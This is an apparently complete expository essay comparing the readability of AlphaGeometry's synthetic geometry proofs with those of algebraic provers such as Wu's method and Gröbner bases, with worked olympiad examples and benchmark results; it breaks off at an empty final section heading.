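# Why AlphaGeometry's proofs can be read and those of algebraic geometry provers cannot

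## Two ways for a computer to prove a geometry theorem

Automated geometry theorem provers are computer programs that prove statements about points, lines and circles. Given a description of a figure and a claim about it, for example that three of the points lie on one line, a prover tries to show that the claim holds for every figure of that description. Researchers have written such programs since the 1950s, and most are either algebraic or synthetic. An algebraic prover gives each point coordinates, turns the figure and the claim into polynomial equations, and decides by elimination (removing one unknown after another) whether the claim follows. A synthetic prover starts from geometric facts, such as equal angles or points on a common circle, and derives further facts until it reaches the claim. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented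 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, the best-known recent synthetic prover.

People prove geometry theorems in both ways too, and a single problem is enough to see the difference.

### One problem, two proofs

Problem 4 of the 2014 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, starts from an acute triangle ABC. Points P and Q lie on side BC, with angle PAB equal to angle BCA and angle CAQ equal to angle ABC. Points M and N are chosen so that P is the midpoint of AM and Q is the midpoint of AN. The task is to prove that lines BM and CN meet on the circle through A, B and C.

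A synthetic proof can start from similar triangles, as Art of Problem Solving's *2014 IMO Problems/Problem 4*, a page on a wiki for contest mathematics, does. It might run like this:

- Triangle PBA shares the angle at B with triangle ABC and has a second angle in common with it, so the two are similar. Triangle QAC is similar to ABC for the same reason at C.
- Hence angles BPA and AQC both equal the triangle's angle at A, and BP/PA = AQ/QC.
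- Since PM = PA and QN = QA, this gives BP/PM = NQ/QC. The angles BPM and NQC are both 180° minus the angle at A, so triangles BPM and NQC are similar, and angle QCN equals angle PMB.
- Call the meeting point X. In triangle XBC the angles at B and C are now equal to two angles of triangle BPM, and those two add up to the angle at A. So angle BXC is 180° minus the angle at A. X and A lie on opposite sides of BC, which puts X on the circle.

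Chen (2014), in *The 55th International Mathematical Olympiad*, a report on the contest by a member of the Taiwanese team, gives a three-line solution that uses no similar triangles. He used barycentric coordinates, which describe a point as a weighted average of the three corners of the triangle. Only the ratios between the entries matter, so A is (1 : 0 : 0) and the midpoint of BC is (0 : 1 : 1). With a, b and c as the lengths of BC, CA and AB, Chen uses PB = c²/a to get P = (0 : a² − c² : c²). Doubling the step from A to P gives M, whose first and third entries are −a² and 2c²; he leaves the second blank because the proof doesn't use it. Similarly, N has −a² and 2b² as its first two entries. Every point of line BM has its first and third entries in the ratio −a² : 2c², and every point of CN has its first two in the ratio −a² : 2b², so the lines meet at (−a² : 2b² : 2c²).

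What remains is to check that this point is on the circle. Schindler and Chen (2012), in *Barycentric Coordinates in Olympiad Geometry*, give the circle's equation as a²yz + b²zx + c²xy = 0. Substituting the three entries produces 4a²b²c² − 2a²b²c² − 2a²b²c², which is zero. (The algebra is not quite free of geometry: the value of PB at the start comes from the same similar triangles that open the synthetic proof.)

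Chen received 7 out of 7 for this problem. The three lines come from his later report, and the script he handed in may have been fuller. He also received 7 for Problem 3, a geometry problem that he solved with a calculation based on the law of cosines. Two of his five teammates scored 0 on it. Contestants call this kind of calculation "bashing", and it is a legitimate method. Kedlaya's (1999) notes for the summer programme that prepares the US team include an appendix on "nonsynthetic methods", which covers trigonometry, vectors, complex numbers and Cartesian coordinates. Schindler and Chen say that anyone with enough stamina for the computation can get complete solutions with such methods, though they think Cartesian coordinates are hopeless for most olympiad problems, because the equation of a circle is awkward and the special points of a triangle have messy coordinates.

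### What seven points mean

The contest has six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* (2025), each contestant receives a whole number from 0 to 7 for each problem, so a perfect score is 42. Before the contest, the Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, each team's leader and deputy leader assess their own contestants' scripts, coordinators independently assess the same scripts, and the two sides meet to agree on the score. The Jury decides any dispute they cannot resolve.

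A solution can therefore earn partial marks. In 2014, Chen's team received fives and sixes as well as sevens and zeros, and 16 points were enough for a bronze medal and 29 for gold. Full marks mean that the graders found nothing missing under the marking scheme. They are weak evidence of elegance, which the regulations reward separately by allowing the Jury to give a special prize to a solution it considers outstanding.

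### Two senses of "readable"

Writers on machine proofs use "readable" for two properties that don't always occur together. A proof is *checkable by hand* if a person can verify each step, and *explanatory* if a person can see from it why the theorem holds.

Chen's solution can be checked quickly, but it is harder to call it explanatory. The last line comes to zero because one term cancels two others, and it is not obvious which feature of the figure this cancellation reflects. The reason is easier to identify in the synthetic proof, where the angles of XBC at B and C are two angles of a triangle whose third angle is already known. Still, it is commonly assumed, not established, that synthetic proofs explain more. *Showing Proofs, Assessing Difficulty* (2024) calls this open to discussion for statements and readers of a certain level, and leaves the question to education research.

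A synthetic proof can also be wrong. The wiki solution to the 2014 problem has a note that one of its steps is circular. Someone was able to find that step because the proof can be checked.

Length affects both how easily a reader can check a proof and how easily they can understand it. Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry on data whose most complex proof has 247 steps. A patient reader could perhaps verify a proof of that length one small step at a time and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

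The reader's knowledge matters as much. Someone who has never met barycentric coordinates cannot follow Chen's three lines, and in 2012 he and Schindler were presenting these coordinates to contestants as a powerful method that hardly anyone knew. In *Improving QED-Tutrix by Automating the Generation of Proofs*, Font, Richard and Gagnon (2018) wanted a prover to supply proofs to QED-Tutrix, a tutoring program for high-school geometry, and they listed readability and accessibility at high-school level as separate requirements. Proofs from Tarski's axioms, a foundation for geometry with convenient computational properties, failed the second because schools teach geometry from Euclid's. Font and colleagues also wanted the prover to allow "inferential shortcuts", which skip steps that a teacher considers too formal to insist on, so what counts as a complete proof varies between classrooms.

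*Measuring the Readability of Geometric Proofs* (Quaresma and Graziani, 2023) examines two published criteria for quantifying readability, discusses the limitations of both, and proposes a third.

### AlphaGeometry in outline

AlphaGeometry alternates between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem statement and applies its rules until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing new. If it gets stuck, the language model proposes an auxiliary point, one not in the problem statement, and the engine starts again with the enlarged figure. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal or the program reaches a set limit on the number of rounds. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle in which AB = AC and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails on its own, so the language model proposes D, the midpoint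 of BC, and two further steps complete the proof. The much harder Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO needs three auxiliary points. In every case the language model only adds points, and the engine does all the deduction.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGeometry's successor. The new system keeps the same division of labour, but has a faster engine, a stronger language model built on Google's Gemini, and several searches that run in parallel and share the facts they find. It can also express more kinds of problem, including some about moving points, so it can state 88 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 per cent.

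The first system's main test was IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues took from the IMOs since 2000 and translated into AlphaGeometry's specialised language. They left out geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which the language cannot express. They could include about three quarters of the remaining geometry problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30.

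On IMO-AG-30, a program scores 1 for each problem it solves and 0 for each it does not, whereas olympiad contestants can earn partial marks out of seven. To compare the two, Trinh and colleagues divided the contestants' marks by seven, so that 4 out of 7 counts as 0.57 of a problem. On that scale, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 15.2 problems for all contestants and 25.9 for gold medallists. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison approximate, since the contestants read the problems in ordinary language and the programs work from translations. The benchmark has a larger limitation as a guide to readability, because an algebraic prover that decides a theorem without printing any proof a person could follow earns the same 1 as a program that writes out a page of reasoning about angles.

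### From 1959 to AlphaGeometry2

The synthetic family is older. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter described a program that used a diagram to help it search for proofs in elementary geometry, and Trinh and colleagues trace the study of auxiliary constructions back to that work. There is no limit to the auxiliary points one could add to a figure, so for decades programs chose among them using templates and rules of thumb that people had written in advance.

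Wu Wen-Tsün published an algebraic method, now called Wu's method, in 1978. It does not depend on finding helpful extra points to add to the figure. In principle it can decide any statement whose assumptions and conclusion are polynomial equations, and Trinh and colleagues write that the field has largely regarded the algebraic branch as solved ever since. In practice the computation can run out of time or memory. Gröbner bases, the other well-known algebraic approach, have the same strengths and the same problem. Search methods are not guaranteed to decide every such statement even in principle, and Trinh and colleagues concede that they are generally weaker than algebraic methods.

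In the 1990s, Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang set out to make computers produce proofs that people could read. *The Area Method* (Janičić, Narboux and Quaresma, 2009) dates their first method, which reasons about the areas of triangles, to the early 1990s. They followed it with a method based on angles in 1996 and the deductive database in 2000. The deductive database applies a fixed list of geometric rules until no new fact appears, and AlphaGeometry's engine is built on an extended version of it. The area method doesn't fit neatly into either the algebraic or the synthetic family. Its inventors wanted it to produce readable proofs, but Font and colleagues and Chervonyi and colleagues both class it as algebraic. So the division between algebraic and synthetic methods may not exactly match the division between unreadable and readable proofs.

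AlphaGeometry appeared in January 2024, and the paper on AlphaGeometry2 followed in October 2025. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that a prover with no language model, which adds auxiliary points at random and runs on ordinary processors, can reach the level of an IMO silver medallist. Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method, which is algebraic, on IMO-AG-30 and found it stronger than Trinh and colleagues had reported. They advise against dismissing it merely because it cannot produce a human-readable proof.

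They do not dispute that an algebraic prover's proofs cannot be read. Both families prove theorems, and the algebraic one has the better guarantees. Chen's seven points for a page of coordinates show that olympiad graders accept algebra as well as geometry. Why, then, can a grader follow a contestant's coordinate proof and AlphaGeometry's proofs, but not the proofs of a program that works in coordinates?

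## What Wu's method and Gröbner bases compute and print

Some coordinate proofs are shorter than synthetic ones and no harder to follow, so coordinates alone cannot explain the difference in readability. One example is the proof of the altitude theorem, which states that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. An altitude is the line through one corner at right angles to the opposite side.

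Place B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (a, b), and let H = (x, y) be the point where the altitudes from B and C cross. Two directions are perpendicular when the product of their horizontal parts and the product of their vertical parts add up to zero. This gives two equations:

- BH is perpendicular to AC: x(c − a) − yb = 0
- CH is perpendicular to AB: (x − c)a + yb = 0

Adding them leaves c(x − a) = 0, which is the condition for AH to be perpendicular to BC. So H lies on the third altitude as well. (The synthetic proof with which Trinh and colleagues illustrate their engine needs two extra points for the same theorem.)

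The algebra takes one line, and anyone who knows the condition for perpendicular lines can check it. So if an algebraic prover's output is unreadable, the cause must be how the program does its algebra or how much of it there is.

### Wu's method step by step

A person can see that adding the two equations will help. A program needs a procedure that works whatever the equations look like, and Wu's method is one. Sun, Ye and Deng (2026), in *Quantum automated theorem proving*, divide it into three steps:

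1. Translate the theorem. The program gives the points coordinates and separates the free ones, which can take any value, from the dependent ones, which the figure then determines. It writes each hypothesis, and the goal, as a polynomial that has to equal zero.
2. Triangulate the hypotheses. The program replaces them with polynomials f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, each of which introduces exactly one new dependent variable. So f₁ contains x₁, f₂ contains x₂ and perhaps x₁, and so on.
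3. Reduce the goal. The program divides the goal by fₙ to get rid of xₙ, divides the remainder by fₙ₋₁ to get rid of xₙ₋₁, and continues down to f₁. If the last remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps for some degenerate figures.

Steps 2 and 3 both rely on pseudo-division, a version of long division that avoids fractions. Suppose that S has degree m in the variable y and leading coefficient s, so that it begins with s·yᵐ, and that T begins with t·yⁿ, where n is no larger than m. The coefficients s and t are usually polynomials in the other variables. One step of pseudo-division replaces S with

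R = t·S − s·yᵐ⁻ⁿ·T

Both products begin with s·t·yᵐ, so these terms cancel and the degree in y falls. The program repeats the step until the degree is below n. The result is the pseudo-remainder of S by T, written prem(S, T, y).

Any values that make S and T zero also make R zero, as *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry*, a set of online notes, points out. This is why step 2 is safe. Step 3 needs an argument in the other direction, from a zero remainder back to the goal. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) describes the relation between the polynomials in a pseudo-division, which in the notation above is

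tᵏ·S = Q·T + R

Here Q is the pseudo-quotient and k counts how often the program multiplied by t. Combining these relations for all the divisions in step 3 gives

I·g = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ + (last remainder)

where g is the goal and I is a product of leading coefficients. In any figure that satisfies the hypotheses, every f is zero. If the last remainder is zero too, then I·g = 0, so g must be zero unless I is. The program therefore has to assume that none of these leading coefficients is zero. These assumptions are the non-degeneracy conditions. *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, an introduction to Wu's method, describes them as conditions of the form p ≠ 0, where p is a polynomial that turns up during triangulation.

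In the altitude theorem, a, b and c are free, and x and y depend on them. Both hypotheses contain y. Pseudo-dividing the first by the second removes y and gives f₁ = bcx − abc. The second hypothesis becomes f₂ = ax + by − ac. The goal, g = cx − ac, doesn't contain y, so the program can skip f₂. Pseudo-dividing g by f₁ then gives bc·g − c·f₁ = 0, which completes the proof.

The leading coefficients of f₁ and f₂ are bc and b, so the program has to assume that b ≠ 0 (A is not on the line BC) and c ≠ 0 (B and C are different points). The one-line proof was a little shorter and reached c(x − a) = 0 without either assumption, so Wu's method proved a slightly weaker result.

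A nonzero final remainder is harder to interpret. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* notes that this simple form of Wu's method is incomplete, so it can fail on a true theorem, and that a more complicated form fixes this. The simple form can fail when a line meets a circle twice, because the same quadratic equation describes both points and the program may be unable to tell them apart.

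A successful proof leaves only the remainder 0, but the non-zero remainder from a failed proof can lead to new theorems. Wang used remainders this way in *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems*. He made up a statement, ran the method, and checked whether any factor of the remainder had a geometric meaning. If one did, he could add "this factor is zero" to the hypotheses and obtain a true theorem.

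### An elimination small enough to check

Sun and colleagues also work through the theorem that the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular. They put the corners at A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), C = (u₂, x₁) and D = (x₂, x₁), which makes CD parallel to AB from the start. Two hypotheses remain:

- h₁ = −x₂ + u₂ − u₁ = 0, which makes AD parallel to BC
- h₂ = −(x₁² + x₂²) + u₁² = 0, which makes AD as long as AB

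The goal is g = x₁² + u₂(x₂ − u₁) = 0. The elimination takes three lines:

- r₁ = −g − h₂ = x₂² − u₂x₂ + u₁u₂ − u₁²
- r₂ = −r₁ − x₂h₁ = u₁x₂ − u₁u₂ + u₁²
- r₃ = −r₂ − u₁h₁ = 0

The first line removes x₁, and the other two remove x₂. A reader can check all three in a few minutes. In Sun and colleagues' supplement, the last two terms of r₂ have the opposite signs, which would make r₃ nonzero. The version above corrects them. The error does not affect the theorem, but a person can find it only because the polynomials have three or four terms each.

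Even a proof this small explains little. The hypotheses and the goal each describe something in the figure, but r₁, what remains after eliminating x₁, has no obvious meaning there.

### Gröbner bases

The Gröbner basis method answers the same question by checking whether the goal belongs to the ideal generated by the hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ. This ideal is the set of all polynomials of the form q₁h₁ + … + qₙhₙ, where each qᵢ can be any polynomial. Every polynomial in the ideal is zero whenever the hypotheses hold, so if the goal belongs to it, the theorem follows. In the altitude theorem, the goal belongs to the ideal because it equals 1·h₁ + 1·h₂.

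It is generally hard to tell whether suitable multipliers exist. Dividing the goal by each hypothesis in turn may not settle the question, because the remainder may depend on the order of the divisions and may be nonzero even when the goal is in the ideal. A Gröbner basis is a different set of polynomials that generates the same ideal, and dividing a polynomial by it leaves a remainder of zero exactly when that polynomial belongs to the ideal. The program computes such a basis, divides the goal by it and checks whether the remainder is zero.

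Two things complicate the membership test. First, the goal g may lie outside the ideal even though one of its powers, such as g², lies inside it. This still proves the theorem, since g² can only be zero when g is. Second, as Wang points out, most geometry theorems are true only when the figure is not degenerate, and a plain membership test would reject them. So the program needs the non-degeneracy conditions before it starts. It can include a condition p ≠ 0 by adding the equation p·z = 1 with a new unknown z, which has no solution when p is zero.

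Kovács and Vujic (2024) write in *Open Source Prover in the Attic* that Wu's method is faster than Gröbner bases, but that elimination with Gröbner bases gives better non-degeneracy conditions. The two outputs look much alike to a reader. Each is a list of polynomials that the program derived from the hypotheses, followed by a remainder of zero.

### How the polynomials grow

Intermediate polynomials become so long because each step of pseudo-division multiplies S by the leading coefficient of T, and T by the leading coefficient of S. Multiplying a polynomial of 20 terms by one of 30 can produce 600 terms. Some of them cancel, but the next division multiplies the result again. Sun and colleagues show that the degree of the result can be nearly as high as the sum of the two inputs' degrees.

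The number of possible terms rises even faster than the degree. A polynomial of degree 4 in 5 variables has at most 126 terms, while one of degree 8 in 10 variables can have up to 43,758.

Wang reports figures from running his provers on 1980s computers. His proof of the Apollonian circle theorem, one of the hardest theorems proved by Wu's method at the time, involved a polynomial of 1,044 terms. Another theorem concerned the intersections of two families of lines, the Pappus lines and the Leisenring lines. Its hypotheses were 30 polynomials in 36 variables, the largest polynomial in the reduction had 10,980 terms, and the proof took about 14 hours of processor time. Wang thought this theorem was probably new, in which case the elimination was the only evidence that it was true.

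Olympiad problems can be just as bad. In Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, the altitudes of an acute triangle ABC meet at H. The circle through H centred at the midpoint of BC cuts line BC at A₁ and A₂. The circles through H centred at the midpoints of CA and AB cut line CA at B₁ and B₂, and line AB at C₁ and C₂. The task is to prove that the six points lie on one circle.

Sun and colleagues put A at (0, 0) and B at (0, x₄), and number the remaining coordinates up to x₂₂. After triangulation they have 16 hypotheses. The last of them is short:

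x₂₂ + x₂₀ − x₄ = 0

This equation appears to mean that C₁ and C₂ are equally far from the midpoint of AB, which is easy to see in the figure. The program uses it to remove x₂₂ from the goal, then uses the next equation to remove x₂₁, and continues until the remainder is zero. The largest pseudo-remainder along the way has 16,172 terms. At 200 terms to a page, it would fill about 80 pages, and it belongs to just one of the equations that make up the goal.

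### What a reader can check in the output

Provers differ in how much of this they print. Wang's program CPS could print a description of the figure in words, the successive reductions and the non-degeneracy conditions. A published proof may contain much less. *Computer-assisted proofs of "Kariya's theorem" with computer algebra* (2023) applies Wu's method to a theorem about three lines in a triangle that meet in one point. The write-up of one proof contains an ordering of 13 variables, a statement that the program turned 13 hypotheses into a triangular set, a list of the variables in each new polynomial and, at the end, a statement that the pseudo-remainder of the goal is 0.

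The least informative programs only answer yes or no. Baeta and Quaresma (2019), in *Towards Ranking Geometric Automated Theorem Provers*, call algebraic provers black boxes for this reason and note that a user cannot check such a proof by hand. Algebraic proofs are on the second-lowest level of the five-level readability scale they use, above only provers with no readable proof at all.

A reader with the full output could still check the hypotheses, which are short and should each match a phrase in the problem. This check matters because the elimination cannot reveal a mistake in translating the problem into polynomials. *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry*, for example, states a theorem about a triangle in which the line from B to the midpoint of AC is perpendicular to AC, and concludes that AB = AC. The polynomial below this statement correctly makes AB equal to BC. A prover given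 the polynomial would report success even though the theorem as worded is false.

When the non-degeneracy conditions are short, such as b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 0, a reader can also work out which figures they exclude, and may learn that the theorem depends on a condition missing from the problem statement. According to Kovács and Vujic, many of the conditions that Wu's method prints are necessary.

Each line of the elimination is a multiplication and a subtraction, so a person could in principle check it by hand. But anyone who expanded 16,172 terms would make mistakes long before the end, and would have no intuition about the figure to help find them. A second computer program can do the check instead, but the reader would then learn only that the theorem is true and when it might fail, not why it is true.

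Another option is to verify the method once instead of checking each proof. *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) proves that the main algorithms of Wu's method are correct, using Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It also cites earlier work that formalised the simple form of the method in Coq, a similar program. Such verification gives good grounds for trusting a prover built on the verified algorithms, but not for trusting older provers, and it doesn't make any elimination easier to understand.

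Some recent work is even further from something a person could read. Sun and colleagues propose running Wu's method on a quantum computer, which would represent each polynomial by its values at chosen points, without collecting its terms into a formula. In *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this on a very small theorem, that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular. They eliminated four variables in turn. At the last step they measured the coefficients of the remainder at three sample points, found that zero was the most likely value every time, and concluded that the remainder was zero.

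None of this is a drawback when a school class just wants to know whether a conjecture is true. The class then needs a quick answer, ideally within 1.5 seconds, and Baeta and Quaresma consider algebraic provers the best choice for that. But they consider these provers "completely useless" for a class that is studying the proof itself.

### The same problem by hand

A contestant can also solve the 2008 problem by calculation, in a few lines. The first step is to find the only possible centre of the circle. The centre must be equally far from A₁ and A₂, which lie on BC at equal distances from its midpoint, so it must be on the perpendicular bisector of BC. The same argument applies to the other two sides, so the centre can only be O, the centre of the circle through A, B and C.

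This suggests taking O as the origin. Write **a**, **b** and **c** for the vectors from O to the corners. They all have the same length R, and a standard fact about triangles is that H is at **a** + **b** + **c**. The midpoint M of BC is at (**b** + **c**)/2. OM is perpendicular to BC, so Pythagoras' theorem gives OA₁² = OM² + MA₁². And MA₁ = MH, because A₁ and H are on the same circle around M. Hence

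OA₁² = |**b** + **c**|²/4 + |**a** + (**b** + **c**)/2|² = 2R² + **a**·**b** + **b**·**c** + **c**·**a**

where the dots stand for the scalar product of two vectors. The same calculation applies to A₂. Swapping the corners of the triangle leaves the last expression unchanged, so B₁, B₂, C₁ and C₂ are at this distance from O as well, and all six points lie on one circle.

This proof can be checked by hand. It also explains why the six distances are equal, since the formula is symmetric in the three corners. The proof is short because of choices the contestant made before calculating. An origin at O makes three lengths equal and gives H a simple formula, whereas an origin at A, with B on an axis, does neither. The contestant also used geometry wherever it was simpler than algebra, for instance to replace MA₁ with MH, and so never needed coordinates for A₁. Chen's barycentric solution to the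 2014 problem was short for similar reasons.

The user of an algebraic prover can make some of these choices too. Wang found that the wording of a theorem and the choice of coordinates directly affect how efficient the proof is. In the secant theorem, for example, one line through a point S cuts a circle at A and C, and another cuts it at B and D. Stated this way, the theorem leads to quadratic equations. Wang instead fixed A, dropped a perpendicular from the centre of the circle to line SA, and defined C as the mirror image of A in that perpendicular. Every new point then satisfied linear equations, and his prover proved the theorem easily. Such preparation shortens the elimination, but once the elimination begins, the program removes the variables in a fixed order and has no step for detecting that an expression is symmetric or that two lengths are equal.

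### How many problems each method solves

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with several older methods on IMO-AG-30. They also used a larger set of 231 problems, which includes textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems. The last three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues' rerun of Wu's method.

| Method | IMO-AG-30 (of 30) | 231-problem set |
|---|---|---|
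| Gröbner bases | 4 | – |
| Wu's method | 10 | 75% |
| Full-angle method | 2 | – |
| Deductive database (DD) | 7 | – |
| DD with algebraic reasoning (DD+AR) | 14 | – |
| DD+AR with human-designed heuristics | 18 | 92.2% |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 98.7% |
| Wu's method, 2024 rerun | 15 | – |
| Wu's method (rerun) or DD+AR | 21 | – |
| Wu's method (rerun) or AlphaGeometry | 27 | – |

The full-angle method is a synthetic method that reasons about angles between lines. Algebraic reasoning (AR) is the part of AlphaGeometry's engine that solves linear equations in directions and lengths. DD+AR is the whole engine, without the language model. The human-designed heuristics are rules for adding auxiliary points.

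Trinh and colleagues allowed the two algebraic methods 48 hours per problem. They used an existing program, Java Geometry Expert (JGEX), for both, so the low counts partly reflect that program. Kovács and Vujic, who now maintain a version of JGEX, write that newer software computes Gröbner bases much faster, such as Giac, the algebra system inside the teaching program GeoGebra. Baeta and Quaresma found large differences between programs when they gave several provers six problems, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. A Gröbner basis prover in the program GCLC ran out of time on four of the six, while GeoGebra's prover, which uses Giac, did so on only one. GCLC's version of Wu's method proved all six, each in less than two seconds.

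People can also help the Gröbner basis method by adding non-degeneracy conditions by hand. Sinha and colleagues mention a master's thesis in which Peter Novotný did this and proved 11 of 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003. This is a much higher rate than 4 out of 30, though on different problems.

For their rerun of Wu's method, Sinha and colleagues translated the IMO-AG-30 problems into JGEX's format by hand and checked that the program had produced the right equations for several of them. Four problems could not be expressed in that format, so the method solved 15 of the 26 problems it attempted. On an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, 14 of the proofs took less than five seconds each and the other took three minutes. On the remaining 11 problems, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes, as expected when polynomials grow so quickly.

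Trinh and colleagues had allowed far more time and counted five fewer successes, so the time limit cannot explain the difference. Both teams used JGEX. The translations may be responsible, since Wang observed that the wording of a theorem matters a great deal, but neither team's results show whether they are.

AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15: Problem 3 from 2021 and one that the benchmark lists as 2008 P1B, evidently part of the six-point problem above. According to Sinha and colleagues, no other automatic prover could solve either at the time. So the available machine proof for the 2008 problem was an elimination, although a contestant can give a readable proof in half a page.

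Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method and DD+AR side by side on each problem and stopped as soon as one succeeded. Together the two solved 21 problems without a language model, between the averages for bronze medallists (19.3) and silver medallists (22.9). Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry in the same way raised its count from 25 to 27, above the gold medallists' average. *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, the workshop version of the same paper, acknowledges human interpretability as a limitation.

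The combined counts do not show this limitation. DD+AR solves 14 of the first combination's 21 problems by itself, so the combination has only algebraic proofs for the other seven. The second combination has synthetic proofs for 25 of its 27 problems and only algebraic proofs for the other two.

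## Earlier provers designed to give readable proofs

Shang-Ching Chou wrote his doctoral thesis on Wu's method in 1985. In 1993 he, Gao and Zhang published the area method, which, like Wu's method, proves theorems by elimination. In a later paper on solid geometry, they write that the area method can produce "short and readable proofs" for a class of statements about plane figures. They also mention a collection of 400 theorems that their program had proved, which includes the complete machine proofs of 100 of them.

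### The area method

Wu's method removes one coordinate at a time. The area method removes whole points, and the expressions along the way consist of quantities that a reader can find in the figure. Janičić and colleagues list three of these:

- The ratio AB/CD of two segments on the same line or on parallel lines. It is positive if the segments point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions.
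- The signed area S(ABC) of a triangle. Its sign depends on whether the corners A, B, C run clockwise or anticlockwise, so swapping two letters changes the sign.
- The Pythagoras difference P(ABC) = AB² + CB² − AC², which is zero when the angle at B is a right angle.

Equations between these quantities express the usual geometric statements. A, B and C lie on one line when S(ABC) = 0. AB is parallel to CD when S(ACD) = S(BCD), because A and B are then equally far from line CD and on the same side of it.

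The user describes the figure as a series of construction steps, each of which adds a point. Some points are free, and others depend on earlier ones, such as the intersection of two lines or the foot of a perpendicular. For each way of constructing a dependent point, and each kind of quantity it can appear in, a fixed lemma rewrites the quantity without that point. The program removes points in reverse order of construction until only free points are left, then simplifies both sides of the goal and compares them.

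The co-side theorem is the basic lemma for intersections. If line PQ meets line AB at M, then

PM/QM = S(PAB)/S(QAB)

The two triangles share the side AB, so their areas are in the same ratio as the heights of P and Q above it. By similar triangles, PM and QM are in that ratio too.

This lemma alone is enough for Ceva's theorem, which Janičić and colleagues use as their introductory example. Take a triangle ABC and a point P. Lines AP, BP and CP meet the opposite sides at D, E and F. The theorem states that

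(AF/FB) · (BD/DC) · (CE/EA) = 1

F is the point where AB meets CP, so the co-side theorem gives AF/BF = S(ACP)/S(BCP). Replacing BF with FB changes the sign on the left, and swapping two letters of an area changes it on the right. The program can therefore eliminate F, and the other two points in the same way:

- AF/FB = S(APC)/S(BCP)
- CE/EA = S(CPB)/S(ABP)
- BD/DC = S(BPA)/S(CAP)

Moving the last letter in S(...) to the front does not change the area, so S(APC) = S(CAP), S(CPB) = S(BCP) and S(BPA) = S(ABP). Each area appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the product is 1.

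Chen's barycentric proof also ended in a cancellation, but its terms were hard to connect with the figure. Here the terms that cancel correspond to the three triangles that P forms with the sides of ABC. This proof is easy to check and also shows why the product is 1.

The method has a narrower scope than Wu's. It can decide any statement built from its list of constructions, but it handles the intersections of a line and a circle only in special cases, mainly when one of the two intersections is already in the figure. The other is then a mirror image of a known point, which is also how Wang simplified the secant theorem for his prover. Janičić and colleagues verified all the lemmas in Coq, so a reader who accepts them only has to check that the program applied each one correctly.

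Many area-method proofs are less attractive than the one for Ceva's theorem. In *Four Geometry Problems to Introduce Automated Deduction in Secondary Schools*, Quaresma and Santos (2022) consider the theorem that the midpoints E, F, G and H of the sides AB, BC, CD and DA of a quadrilateral form a parallelogram. In the school proof, EF and HG are parallel to each other because both are parallel to the diagonal AC. Likewise, FG and EH are both parallel to BD.

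For the sides EF and GH, the area method starts from S(EGH) = S(FGH). Since H is the midpoint of DA, an area with H as a corner is the average of the areas with D and with A in its place. Using this rule for all four midpoints and multiplying by 8 leaves

S(DAC) + S(DBC) + S(ABC) + S(ABD) = S(DBC) + S(ABC) + S(ABD) + S(ACD)

which is true because S(DAC) = S(ACD). By hand this takes a few lines. The program GCLC needed four pages and 105 steps, of which 12 were eliminations, 21 were geometric simplifications and 72 were algebraic ones. Much of the length comes from printing every rearrangement, which a better printout could leave out. But even the short version never uses the fact that EF and HG are parallel to AC, which is the reason a teacher would give.

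### Proofs with directed angles

Areas are awkward for reasoning about circles, where most human proofs use angles. The full-angle method reasons about angles directly. Chou, Gao and Zhang collected 110 theorems with machine proofs of this kind in a 1994 technical report, which Baeta and Quaresma cite. The journal article on the method followed two years later.

A full angle is a directed angle: the angle that turns one line onto another, counted modulo 180 degrees. With ∠[l, m] for the angle from line l to line m, the main rules include:

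- ∠[l, m] + ∠[m, n] = ∠[l, n]
- ∠[l, m] = 0 exactly when l and m are parallel or the same line
- ∠[PA, PB] = ∠[QA, QB] when A, B, P and Q lie on one circle

Suppose that two circles meet at P and Q. A line through P meets the first circle again at A and the second at C, and a line through Q meets them again at B and D. Then AB is parallel to CD. A proof by full angles is a short calculation:

- ∠[AB, CD] = ∠[BA, BQ] + ∠[DQ, DC], because B, Q and D lie on one line
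- = ∠[PA, PQ] + ∠[PQ, PC], by the circle rule, once for each circle
- = ∠[PA, PC] = 0, because A, P and C lie on one line

The calculation above covers every arrangement of the points. With ordinary angles, the proof would need several cases, since two angles may be equal in one drawing and add up to 180° in another.

However, some familiar theorems are false for full angles. *A Rule-based Theorem Prover* (Teles, Santos and Quaresma, 2023) points out that the side-angle-side rule for congruent triangles is one of them. Two triangles can have sides of length 3 and 4 that meet at 60° in one triangle and at 120° in the other. With suitable orientations, the full angles are equal, but the third sides are √13 and √37. So a prover that uses full angles must either do without this rule or add conditions to it, and a student who reads its proofs has to learn a new meaning of "angle".

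### The deductive database and JGEX

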